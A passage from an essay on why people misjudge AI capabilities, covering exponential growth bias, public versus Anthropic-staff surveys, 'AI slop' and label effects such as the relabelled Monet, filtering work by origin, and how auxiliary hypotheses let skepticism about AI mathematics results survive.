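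Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI were an exception. Among them, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but it is what one would expect if failures on easy tasks mislead mainly people who have little other information about AI.

The experiment also gave participants a much more representative sample of the AI's work than the internet does. They saw all ten attempts and then a summary of the error rate. Online, people mostly see what somebody thought worth sharing. Anyone can tell that a chatbot has miscounted the letters in a word, and the mistake is funny, whereas only a specialist can appreciate a new proof in combinatorics. If 100 million people each ask one question a day, and one answer in 100,000 is absurd, there will be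 1,000 absurd answers a day that could be shared. A social media feed could look about the same if such answers were ten times rarer. One more screenshot shows that the system can fail in that way, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is almost no evidence of how often the system fails like that or of what else it can do.

### Exponential growth bias

People also underestimate growth that compounds. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave participants an index of pollution for five years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right figure. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help, and neither did daily experience with growth processes.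 But in March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans were misreading the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear, and that warning them about the error improved their estimates.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of this bias, but does not test the idea. It cites a trend in which AI capabilities double every seven months. The usual measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If AI has gone from one-hour to two-hour tasks in seven months, someone who extends this in a straight line will expect six-hour tasks after another 28 months, while continued doubling would give 32-hour tasks. Because of the same bias, a person who last tried a chatbot 28 months ago may well allow for some improvement since then, but too little.

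All of this assumes that the growth is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. The paper meant this as a warning about how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast. The mathematical results since then don't look like a slowdown, though they aren't measured on METR's scale. If the curve flattens, a person who expected linear progress could be more accurate than one who expected doubling.

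If growth continues, the bias could explain why someone expects too little of AI in 2030 or is surprised by each new result. Even then, it can't explain why someone rejects a result that already exists, because accepting a checked proof, for example, requires no extrapolation. Insiders may also have the bias, since experience with growth didn't help Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants.

### What the public and insiders expect

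In the same newsletter, Goldman wrote that people in Silicon Valley often complain that outsiders don't appreciate how fast AI is advancing and think progress has stalled. She replied that public skepticism was a rational response to what people stood to lose, not a failure to understand AI. Her reply is mostly about whether AI is good for people, but the complaint is a factual claim about what the public knows, which surveys can test.

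In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked US adults and Anthropic employees mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). The samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, according to PyTorchKR's detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The researchers asked when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups gave similar answers about the present but differed greatly about the future and about how much time AI saves.

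| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 (people with jobs) | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |

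The public didn't rate present AI systems much lower than the staff did, which is evidence against ignorance of those systems being the main reason for the gap in expectations. In Anthropic's survey of late 2025, 75% of Americans also rated AI as good as humans or better at research, although many office workers probably took "research" to mean looking things up. The typical American also expects more than a little change. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median US adult's answers implied that the economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, roughly twice its usual rate. The median for staff was 17.1%.

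But the survey can't rule out the story for everyone. It compared the general public with insiders, not skeptics with believers, and two groups can agree on average while many individuals are badly wrong. Its online panel left out adults who don't use the internet. The analysis also excluded people who answered "don't know" (between 12% and 21% of the public sample, depending on the question), who may include many of those who know least about AI. With them included, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would be between 31% and 34%. Agreement about ordinary tasks such as emails also doesn't show that both groups knew what AI could do in mathematics.

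The staff's forecasts can't be assumed correct either. Employees of an AI company have better information about what is coming, but they also chose to work there and stand to gain if they are right. The researchers interpret the gap as a difference in how the two groups experience AI. The groups don't seem to disagree about how the economy works, since in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The figures on time saved fit this interpretation, because even among people who use AI at work, the staff reported much larger savings. However, a lot of the difference may come from the work itself, since Anthropic employs many programmers and AI is particularly good at programming.

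Whether hands-on use changes what people believe about AI is harder to establish. In Anthropic's late-2025 survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried that it would displace jobs, compared with 70% of those who never used it at work. Users may have discovered AI's limits or learned to work with it, or less worried people may take up AI sooner. Nearly two-thirds of those who used it daily both at work and at home described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Worry about jobs is also a poor measure of what people think AI can do. A better test would give a randomly chosen half of a group regular use of a current model for a few months, then ask everyone in the group what AI can do.

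Public expectations can change quickly. PyTorchKR notes that the share of US adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% when the polling firm Morning Consult put the questions to another 7,613 people in late September. This was the largest change on any question. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result between the two surveys, which may have contributed to the rise, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell.

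## How the label "AI" and the word "slop" affect judgement

People who come across AI work often know that AI made it, and knowing this can change how they rate the same work. Psychologists call this change a label effect. If label effects were large, people could see plenty of good AI work and still conclude that AI does bad work.

### Two meanings of "slop"

"Slop" meant soft mud in the eighteenth century and later the kitchen waste that farmers feed to pigs. Internet users began applying it to AI output around 2022, when image generators became popular. The programmer Simon Willison helped spread the term with a May 2024 blog post comparing it to "spam". He used it for mindlessly generated material pushed on people who didn't ask for it, and said that not all AI-generated content is slop. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defining it as low-quality digital content,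 usually produced in quantity with AI. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop".

Some people use "slop" to mean bad, mass-produced work, while others use it for anything AI makes. Someone who uses it in the first sense can be right or wrong about the work. A simple way to tell which sense someone means is to ask whether they would take the word back if they learned that a person made the work.

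It is often impossible to tell from a single remark whether a critic is judging a text or reacting to the fact that an AI wrote it. In May 2026 Scott Aaronson shared a story about the ancient Israelites that GPT-5.5 Pro had written for him, the first AI story he had wanted to read more than once. Aaronson (2026) recalled in *On hope* that commenters called it obvious AI slop. They may have been right, but they knew before reading it that an AI had written it.

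In late 2025 the AI researcher Louis Rosenberg complained in VentureBeat that influencers were using "AI slop" to belittle impressive work, which he called a collective state of "AI denial". His complaint is fair when the word is used in its second sense. But he relied partly on the fact that most organizations were raising their AI budgets, which is weak evidence that the output was good. And someone who calls the junk in their feed slop may have no opinion about what the best models can do.

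### Separating the work from the label

Researchers can test whether people are reacting to a work or to its origin in two ways. They can show everyone the same work and tell a random half that AI made it, which makes any difference in the ratings a label effect. Or they can show AI and human works without labels, so that any difference reflects the works themselves.

Neither method can replace the other. Labelling experiments usually take all their material from one source, so they can't show whether AI or human work is better, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out. The results of blind comparisons depend heavily on which works the researchers pick.

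The same paper describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. An AI label lowered trust only when readers believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. Since the internet is such a mixture, an experiment that shows each person a single work could understate the effect of labels in ordinary life.

### Poems, stories and pictures

Porter and Machery's 2024 poetry experiment used both methods, but it is now mostly of historical interest because its AI poems came from ChatGPT 3.5. It used five poems by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT wrote in the styles of other poets. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyzed the data. The 230 participants who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the human ones 4.18. They correctly guessed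 whether a human or AI wrote a poem 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Among another 466 participants, those told that a named poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI program had. The poets' fame may explain some of that difference.

The largest set of label experiments on creative writing found a smaller effect. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling people that AI had written a text lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that rate, a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7. The researchers could not reliably shrink this penalty by giving the AI a name and a face,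 having participants read about AI's abilities first, or varying the characters in the stories. Saying that a person had written the text with AI's help lowered ratings about as much as saying that AI had written it alone.

Nearly all the texts in these experiments came from ChatGPT, so perhaps the label only drew attention to real weaknesses. Raj and colleagues tested this with five prize-winning short stories by human writers. Their *Online Appendix* reports that among 1,572 participants, those told that AI had written the stories rated their appeal about 0.39 points lower. In another experiment in the appendix, with 2,755 people, the label clearly affected ratings of enjoyment but not of creativity or quality. In another, participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read a second text, and the label did not significantly change how many did.

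The penalty went along with lower perceived authenticity in every experiment that measured it. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a reader can reasonably care less about a poem on grief when nobody was grieving, and still think it well written. Some people value art partly for its origin, whereas origin has no bearing on whether a proof is valid. A lower rating for enjoyment is therefore very weak evidence of what the reader thinks AI can do. A lower rating for quality is better evidence of a misjudgment, since the words are the same under either label.

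Other experiments have found no penalty. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave each of 254 people one of two very short AI stories. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI's name and 4.37 with no author, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The label did change people's estimates of the writing time, from 148 minutes for the human author to 6 for the AI. But the experiment was too small to contradict Raj and colleagues. Its results are compatible with anything from an AI penalty of about 0.6 points to a small AI bonus, and a 6% penalty, about 0.3 points, falls within that range.

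The AI label may also lower people's ratings of a work without changing their behaviour. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* describes an experiment in which participants rated a story lower when told that AI had written it, but spent as much money and reading time on it as those who thought a human had written it.

AI systems have the same bias, apparently to a greater degree. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports a bias toward texts labeled as human-written of 13.7 percentage points in people and 34.3 in AI models. Wounded human pride therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the models may have learned the bias from human writing.

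MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three written by people and three by AI. They rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality, and ratings rose by a further 3% when readers believed the author was human, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). On these figures, the label affected ratings about half as much as the text did. But with only three stories of each kind, the 6% difference could reflect those particular stories more than AI writing in general.

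*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writing by graduates of creative writing programs with writing by three leading models. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, experts preferred the human writing, while many ordinary readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained a model on an author's books, even the experts often preferred the AI's version (University of Michigan, *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it*, 2026). So a critic who found ordinary chatbot prose bad may have judged it accurately, but would have been wrong to think that AI could do no better.

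The absence of labels can also distort people's view of AI. In late 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked readers which ones humans had made. Chen and colleagues analyzed the answers of 11,123 people. Half of them classified 60% or fewer of the pictures correctly. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favorite, and 80% of those who did thought a person had made it.

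This is sometimes called the toupee fallacy. Someone who says all toupees look bad has noticed only the bad ones. A person who credits good AI pictures to human artists and recognizes the bad ones as AI will likewise conclude that AI art is bad, however good it gets. The blog's readers weren't typical of the public, and the blogger had removed pictures with obvious defects, so the percentages would differ with other people and pictures. The opinions also came after the test, so the data can't show that mistaken guesses caused them. The same mechanism should still operate wherever people can't see who made something.

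### Advice from algorithms

People distrust algorithms in some experiments and favor them in others. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people turned against an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, and named this "algorithm aversion". In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Their participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, or predicted how popular songs would be, and then received advice. They relied more on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

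The two results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly after people had seen the algorithm fail, and most of Logg and colleagues' participants had seen no failures. Their tasks also had numerical answers, and people tend to expect machines to do well on such tasks. However, Logg and colleagues found that people who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result, so expertise may not protect people from underrating a machine.

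### Code, scientific papers and proofs

Taste matters much less in judging computer code, and the evidence for a penalty there is mixed. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the engineer was told that the author had used AI, and whether the author was described as junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author's competence, while the junior label lowered both.

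Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The whole penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code. The penalty may fade as people gain experience with AI, or people who think badly of AI may avoid using it. Only an experiment that randomly assigned experience with AI could distinguish these explanations. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message beside the code. The label also described AI as a tool, whereas in an older experiment, engineers rejected code more often when it was labelled as entirely a machine's work.

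There is less evidence about scientific papers. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, knew of no study that had tested whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating. They tested AI reviewers instead, using 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and changing only the statement. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, but none gave significantly lower ratings when it said that AI had helped with the writing or the code.

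A few studies come close to testing how the label affects people's judgement. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues had experts edit abstracts that began as either AI or human drafts. Reviewers who didn't know the origin accepted both kinds about equally often. Hazra and colleagues also cite an experiment on German theses in which evaluators favored whichever text had the human label, even when the label was false. By contrast, Leysen and colleagues describe machine learning experts who compared three versions of an abstract and most often chose the one AI had edited, though some of them knew which it was.

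No published experiment seems to have tested how an AI label affects people's judgement of a proof. Researchers could easily give mathematicians the same argument, tell half of them that a doctoral student wrote it and half that a language model did, and record how many accept it and how long they spend looking for errors. Until someone does this, any estimate of the penalty for an AI proof is a guess. The label can't change the result when a program such as Lean checks the proof, though it may still affect whether anyone reads the paper.

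### A real Monet with an AI label

On 12 May 2026 the anonymous artist SHL0MS posted on X a cropped photograph of one of Monet's *Water Lilies* paintings, which hangs in Munich. He added the site's "Made with AI" label, wrote "i just generated an image in the style of a Monet painting using ...", and asked people to describe in detail what made it inferior to a real Monet.

PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* (2026) collected replies to the post, which Aaronson called one of the greatest social experiments of all time. One person found "no cohesion to the depth and color choices". Another wrote that the reflections were just noise, whereas Monet had understood how light behaves on water. Others said that the picture felt less lively than a Monet or made them feel nothing, and one called it slop that achieved "like 20%" of Monet's style. Many deleted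 their replies after it came out that the painting was real.

The person who called a Monet slop was clearly using the second sense of the word. SHL0MS's joke was very good, but it was not an experiment. Nobody saw the same picture with a correct label, so we can't tell how many faults people would have found anyway. SHL0MS had also asked only for faults, so people who admired the picture or had no opinion had little reason to answer. Some of the criticism may have been fair to the image on the screen, since a crop can spoil a composition and a photograph lacks the texture of paint.

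Many people weren't fooled. Lichtenberg (2026), in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*, quotes an art historian who recognized a detail from a late Monet by its brush strokes, and a painter who called the picture "a very credible Monet". The blog 40 Years In The Desert noted that many replies identified it as authentic almost immediately. The 6.7 million in Lichtenberg's headline is very unlikely to be the number of critics, and his article gives no figure for how many people replied or what share of them were fooled.

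Raj and colleagues' test with prize-winning stories was a controlled version of this stunt, and the effect was much milder. Readers who believed that AI had written the stories liked them somewhat less, but nothing in the figures suggests that they thought the stories were garbage. The experiments are a better guide to how the label affects most people than the replies to SHL0MS, which show how strongly it can affect some.

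### When it makes sense to filter by origin

Avoiding AI work can still be reasonable. People don't have time to judge everything they might read on its merits, and a great deal of AI work is bad.

In late 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced that the journal *Physics Letters B* had published a paper of his based on an original idea from GPT-5. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, examined the paper and found that it was wrong. The mathematician Peter Woit quotes his reaction in *Theoretical Physics Slop*. Oppenheim was excited by how fast AI was improving, but he expected a wave of "papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct", and he welcomed his readers to "the era of science slop". His worry was that AI can produce the outward signs of competence, such as sophisticated formalism, which reviewers had relied on to decide what deserved attention.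 (A commenter signing as Sabine thought it harsh to call the paper nonsense, but also expected a year or two of slop.)

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where physicists and mathematicians post papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that October's total was even higher.

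Programmers have the same problem with pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. The difference per change is modest, but AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing changes without reducing the effort of reviewing them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review.

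Whether to filter by origin depends on three quantities: the share of AI items that are good (p), the value of finding a good one (v) and the cost of judging one (c). Reading AI items is worth the time only if

p × v > c

Suppose a specialist needs five hours to judge a paper, and a good paper saves her fifty hours of her own work. She should read AI papers if more than 10% of them are good. If only 2% are, she loses an average of four hours on each one she reads, so she is right to skip them all.

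Now suppose she has a check that takes six minutes, passes 90% of good papers and lets through 1% of bad ones. She reads only the papers that pass.

| Share of AI papers that are good | Hours gained per paper by reading them all | Hours gained per paper by checking first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| 10% | 0 | +3.9 |
| 30% | +10.0 | +12.0 |

With the check, AI papers are worth her time even if only one in 200 is good. If 2% of the papers are good, about two-thirds of those that pass will be good. In mathematics, a Lean proof with a vetted statement can serve as this kind of check. Most fields have nothing comparable, so filtering by origin is much easier to defend in theoretical physics or literary publishing.

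The filter also fails when quality rises, and the person using it is badly placed to notice, since she no longer reads the papers that would change her mind. She could open a few at random every few months. She could also use narrower categories than "AI". A rule based on anonymous submissions would have discarded all 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, although readers found faults in very few of them. (At arXiv's new rate, one person would need thirty years to post that many.)

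Filtering work by origin also requires identifying that origin. Four physicists who judged research proposals for *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) correctly identified 79% of the AI-written ones and 72% of the human ones, so a filter based on their guesses would have rejected more than a quarter of the human work. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, describes university lecturers who recognized only 57% of AI texts. Relying on authors to disclose AI use is hardly better. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. A filter based on disclosure would therefore have caught mostly honest authors and discouraged others from disclosing.

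A specialist can reasonably skip a pile of AI papers because only 2% are good, but that percentage is her only evidence that any particular one is wrong. Once other people have read a paper or checked its claims, she no longer needs to dismiss it to save time, and their findings should count for far more than the "AI" label.

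## How a belief survives results that count against it

Someone can accept that an AI's proof is correct and still believe that AI can't do mathematics, by assuming that people did the hard part or that the problem was easier than it looked. Philosophers call a side assumption like this an auxiliary hypothesis. Such assumptions can be excuses, but some are true, and a person who never made one would have to give up a well-supported belief after every odd result.

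### No result tests a belief alone

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) traces the problem to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. A prediction of where a planet will appear depends on a theory of gravity and on assumptions about how telescopes work and which other bodies are nearby. If the planet appears somewhere else, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all beliefs about the world.

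Blaming a side assumption can be the right decision. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and in 1845 Le Verrier and Adams saved the theory by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. A year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the orbit.

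The belief that AI can't do real mathematics implies that no AI system will prove a hard new theorem on its own. An announced proof contradicts that belief only if we also assume that the problem was hard and that the system did the work.

### What an excuse costs

Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to divide the blame. Let h be the main belief, a the ordinary assumption that goes with it, and d a result that can't happen if both are true. Then

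P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI cannot do real mathematics (h), and then an AI produces a mathematical result. They can keep the belief if the result was trivial or people steered the machine. Let a be the opposite, that the result was hard and the machine did it unaided. If they give the excuse a 20% chance, P(a | h) is 80%. The result rules out h and a both being true, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Their confidence in h should therefore fall to 0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.72), or about 64%.

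In the formula, the result is certain to appear unless h and a are both true. It would be more realistic to give the result a probability of 50% if AI can do mathematics or the excuse holds, and zero otherwise. The result then has a probability of 10% if the belief is true and 50% if it is false, so by Bayes's rule the odds on the belief fall from 9:1 to 9:5, which is again a probability of 64%. In general, each result multiplies the odds on the belief by the probability of the excuse.

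What happens after several results depends on whether each one needs its own excuse.

| Results | Excuses needed, each 20% likely | Belief that AI cannot do mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% |
| One | One | 64% |
| Two | Two, independent of each other | 26% |
| Three | Three, independent of each other | 7% |
| Three | One that explains them all | 64% |
| Thirty | One that explains them all | 64% |

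The excuse that a particular problem happened to be easy doesn't explain the next result. Someone who accepts the excuse that the companies always cheat can use it to explain every later result, and so gives no weight to further announcements, as in the earlier example of ten announcements from one company.

This requires the person to believe more strongly that there was cheating. If they thought at the start that cheating was 20% likely, whether or not AI could do mathematics, the first result should raise that to about 71%. They are now committed to a substantial claim that other people can investigate.

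Most people probably hold a mixture of excuses. Suppose a person thinks there is a 2% chance that every company cheats every time, and otherwise needs a new excuse for each result, with a 20% chance of being true. Three results lower their belief from 90% to about 20%. But further results from companies can never lower it below 15%, and almost all of the remaining belief depends on cheating. This might be why arguments that begin with the details of one proof so often end in distrust of the whole industry.

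Distrust of a whole source can be correct. In the 1920s, Rutherford's and Pettersson's laboratories disagreed about whether bombarded atoms emitted certain particles. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick then showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been there. The tobacco industry also attacked a whole source, Gershman notes, when it tried to undermine research on smoking, but Chadwick had tested the people he was discrediting.

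Some evidence suggests that people revise a belief less when one excuse covers all the contrary results than when each result needs its own. Gershman describes a 1983 experiment in which Weber and Crocker found that people revised a stereotype more when contradictory traits were spread across many members of the group than when they were concentrated in a few, perhaps because people could set those few aside as special cases. If this carries over to AI, ten results from several companies and fields should move a skeptic more than ten from one company.

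People also invent excuses for beliefs they have no stake in. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, gave 119 people short reports, followed by information that didn't fit. One report described Tom W., an orderly, self-centered student with little sympathy for others, and participants then learned that he was training to teach handicapped children. They had already been told that the psychological tests behind the report were of uncertain validity. Only 8% questioned the report, while 75% made up an explanation that reconciled it with the new information, such as that Tom had had a hard childhood and wanted to help. Across all three scenarios, 52% of answers added an assumption and 37% doubted the original report, though most people did doubt it in the scenario about physical evidence. Some of the invented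 explanations could have been true, so these results don't prove bad reasoning. They do suggest that people commonly invent such explanations, and that doing so is poor evidence of denial.

Gershman argues that a perfectly rational person with a strong belief and a plausible excuse would also look stubborn. He doesn't claim that people are this rational, and he notes that nobody has yet measured people's beliefs and side assumptions separately and tested the model on them. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum rejects the Bayesian account and argues that people change their beliefs in ways that maintain a "psychological immune system", which protects them rather than tracking the evidence. Both accounts predict that people will make excuses, but only the Bayesian account requires them to become less confident in the belief when an excuse fails.

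### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists normally protect the core of a theory with a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, and he saw nothing shameful in this. He judged changes to the belt by whether they led to new predictions and whether some of those came true. The assumption that Neptune existed met this test, because astronomers used it to work out where to look and found the planet there. Proposing Vulcan was also reasonable, because it led to a prediction too, but Le Verrier continued to believe in Vulcan until he died, even though the prediction had failed.

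Some excuses only restore agreement between a theory and the evidence. Karl Popper made this complaint about a defense of the ether, the medium through which light was thought to travel. Michelson and Morley's experiments in the late nineteenth century seemed to contradict the ether theory, and FitzGerald and Lorentz replied that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to produce those results.

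Gershman's formula allows such excuses, though it gives the far-fetched ones a low probability. People can't easily settle how probable an excuse is, but they can often agree on what else would be true if it were right.

### The comments on the unit distance result

On 27 May 2026, Aaronson wrote about OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, which drew more than 200 comments. Six days later, he summarized the doubters as believing that AI had produced a heap of garbage by brute force, that mathematicians had sifted some proofs out of it, that the problem was trivial combinatorics, and that the mathematicians involved weren't real mathematicians anyway.

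This is a critic's summary of mostly anonymous people who had annoyed him, and it combines several of them into one person. Much of the harshest material came from one commenter, Ryan, whom Aaronson eventually called a troll and stopped publishing. Another commenter, who complained that mathematics is more than isolated puzzles, also called the disproof "a great achievement of AI". Aaronson had held back other comments and suspected that AI had written some of those he published. The thread therefore shows which excuses people make and how well they hold up, but it can't be used to estimate how many people believe them.

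Ryan compared the disproof to the computer proof of the four-color theorem in the 1970s, in which a machine worked through a long list of cases. If he were right, the answer should be something that a machine could find by checking arrangements of points one by one. But Erdős's conjecture was about growth. It held that among n points, the number of pairs one unit apart is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n increases. No single arrangement can contradict that. OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory to construct an endless family of arrangements with n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is fixed at about 10^(−38). (The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.)

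A more careful version of the brute-force excuse is that the model tries a great many arguments and occasionally one works. This predicts a low success rate, and OpenAI's October release did have results on only about 9% of the problems tried. But a low success rate doesn't distinguish machines from people very well. Joshua Zelinsky, a mathematician who replied to Ryan, guessed that he made publishable progress on about one in thirty of the problems he seriously thought about.

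Ryan relied on the writer Cal Newport, as quoted in Gary Marcus's newsletter, for the claim that people had sifted out the proof. Newport had written that mathematicians found the counterexample inside a long transcript and turned it into a proof. Daniel Litt, who had helped to check and simplify the argument, replied in the thread that this was false. As he understood it, the model had recognized that it had a proof and written it up in understandable form. Ryan had already dismissed Litt as a witness because of Litt's politics.

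It is harder to rule out that someone at OpenAI steered the model. The company released a 125-page log, but staff could have restarted the model whenever it went wrong and published only the run that worked. One test is whether anyone already understands the idea behind a proof when it comes out. Aaronson (2026) writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that after OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks working out the argument from the machine's write-up. She worked with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, other leading specialists and GPT-6 Astra. A hidden human author would have had to solve a problem that had defeated these people, then stay silent while they struggled to understand the solution. That is possible, but it would be hard to give it a 20% chance. For the Riemann hypothesis, however, the claim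 of human steering is true, since Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months and said so.

"Only combinatorics" was a fair description of AI's mathematical successes in May. One commenter wrote that "for the moment" AI had made no breakthrough in theory-heavy fields such as algebraic geometry. But using that description as a reason to keep believing that AI can't do real mathematics assumes that AI will go on failing outside combinatorics. By early December, AI had produced major results on the equations of fluid flow, the zeros of the zeta function and four-dimensional topology. Another commenter had noted that successful AI arguments were still short, but expected that to change. The Navier–Stokes solution, which appeared within four months, was 166 pages long.

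The belief survives in a narrower form. The commenter who had called the disproof a great achievement said they would take notice when an AI could settle Grothendieck's standard conjectures, which are among the deepest problems in algebraic geometry. Aaronson replied by predicting that AI would solve significant open problems in that field. Both are good tests because people will be able to tell who was right. But the commenter's is far more demanding, because no human mathematician has settled the conjectures since they were posed in the 1960s. Failing it would not show that an AI was worse than human mathematicians.

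Several commenters also distinguished solving problems from building theories. Most later results don't test whether AI can build theories, since they answer questions that people had already posed. Moshkovitz's account of the Unique Games proof is weak evidence that AI can do some of this work, though what she describes falls well short of founding a new branch of mathematics. She regards the proof's main innovation as a new code, a scheme for representing information with built-in redundancy, and considers other ingredients interesting in their own right.

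The claim that the experts weren't real mathematicians implies no prediction about AI. Ryan said this about Timothy Gowers, who has a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Another commenter pointed out that it also conflicts with Ryan's claim that people had done the real work, since those people would have to be good enough to disprove Erdős's conjecture. Lean has since made the experts' standing much less important. Within days of the unit distance result, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Nexus system had settled nine other Erdős problems, with all the proofs in Lean.

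A commenter who signed as "anon" came closest to an excuse that could be used to dismiss any result. They refused to credit AI with any result from a company's internal model, because companies preparing to sell shares have a motive to exaggerate and nobody outside controls the conditions. Aaronson replied that, by this standard, nobody could have credited Andrew Wiles with proving Fermat's Last Theorem until surgeons had dissected his brain. The comparison is not quite fair. The commenter was worried that people had secretly done the work, and a company that employs mathematicians could hide this more easily than Wiles could have.

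Unlike Ryan, this commenter named a test they would accept: First Proof, the set of research problems chosen by outside specialists. By the commenter's account, AI had solved only two problems in the first round. Later in the thread, they reported that in the second round GPT-5.5 Pro, a publicly available model, had solved up to five of the ten problems with no extra software around it, and that all the teams together had solved up to seven, although some people accepted only three. The commenter had expected a result closer to the first round's. They called five "a fine result" and congratulated OpenAI.

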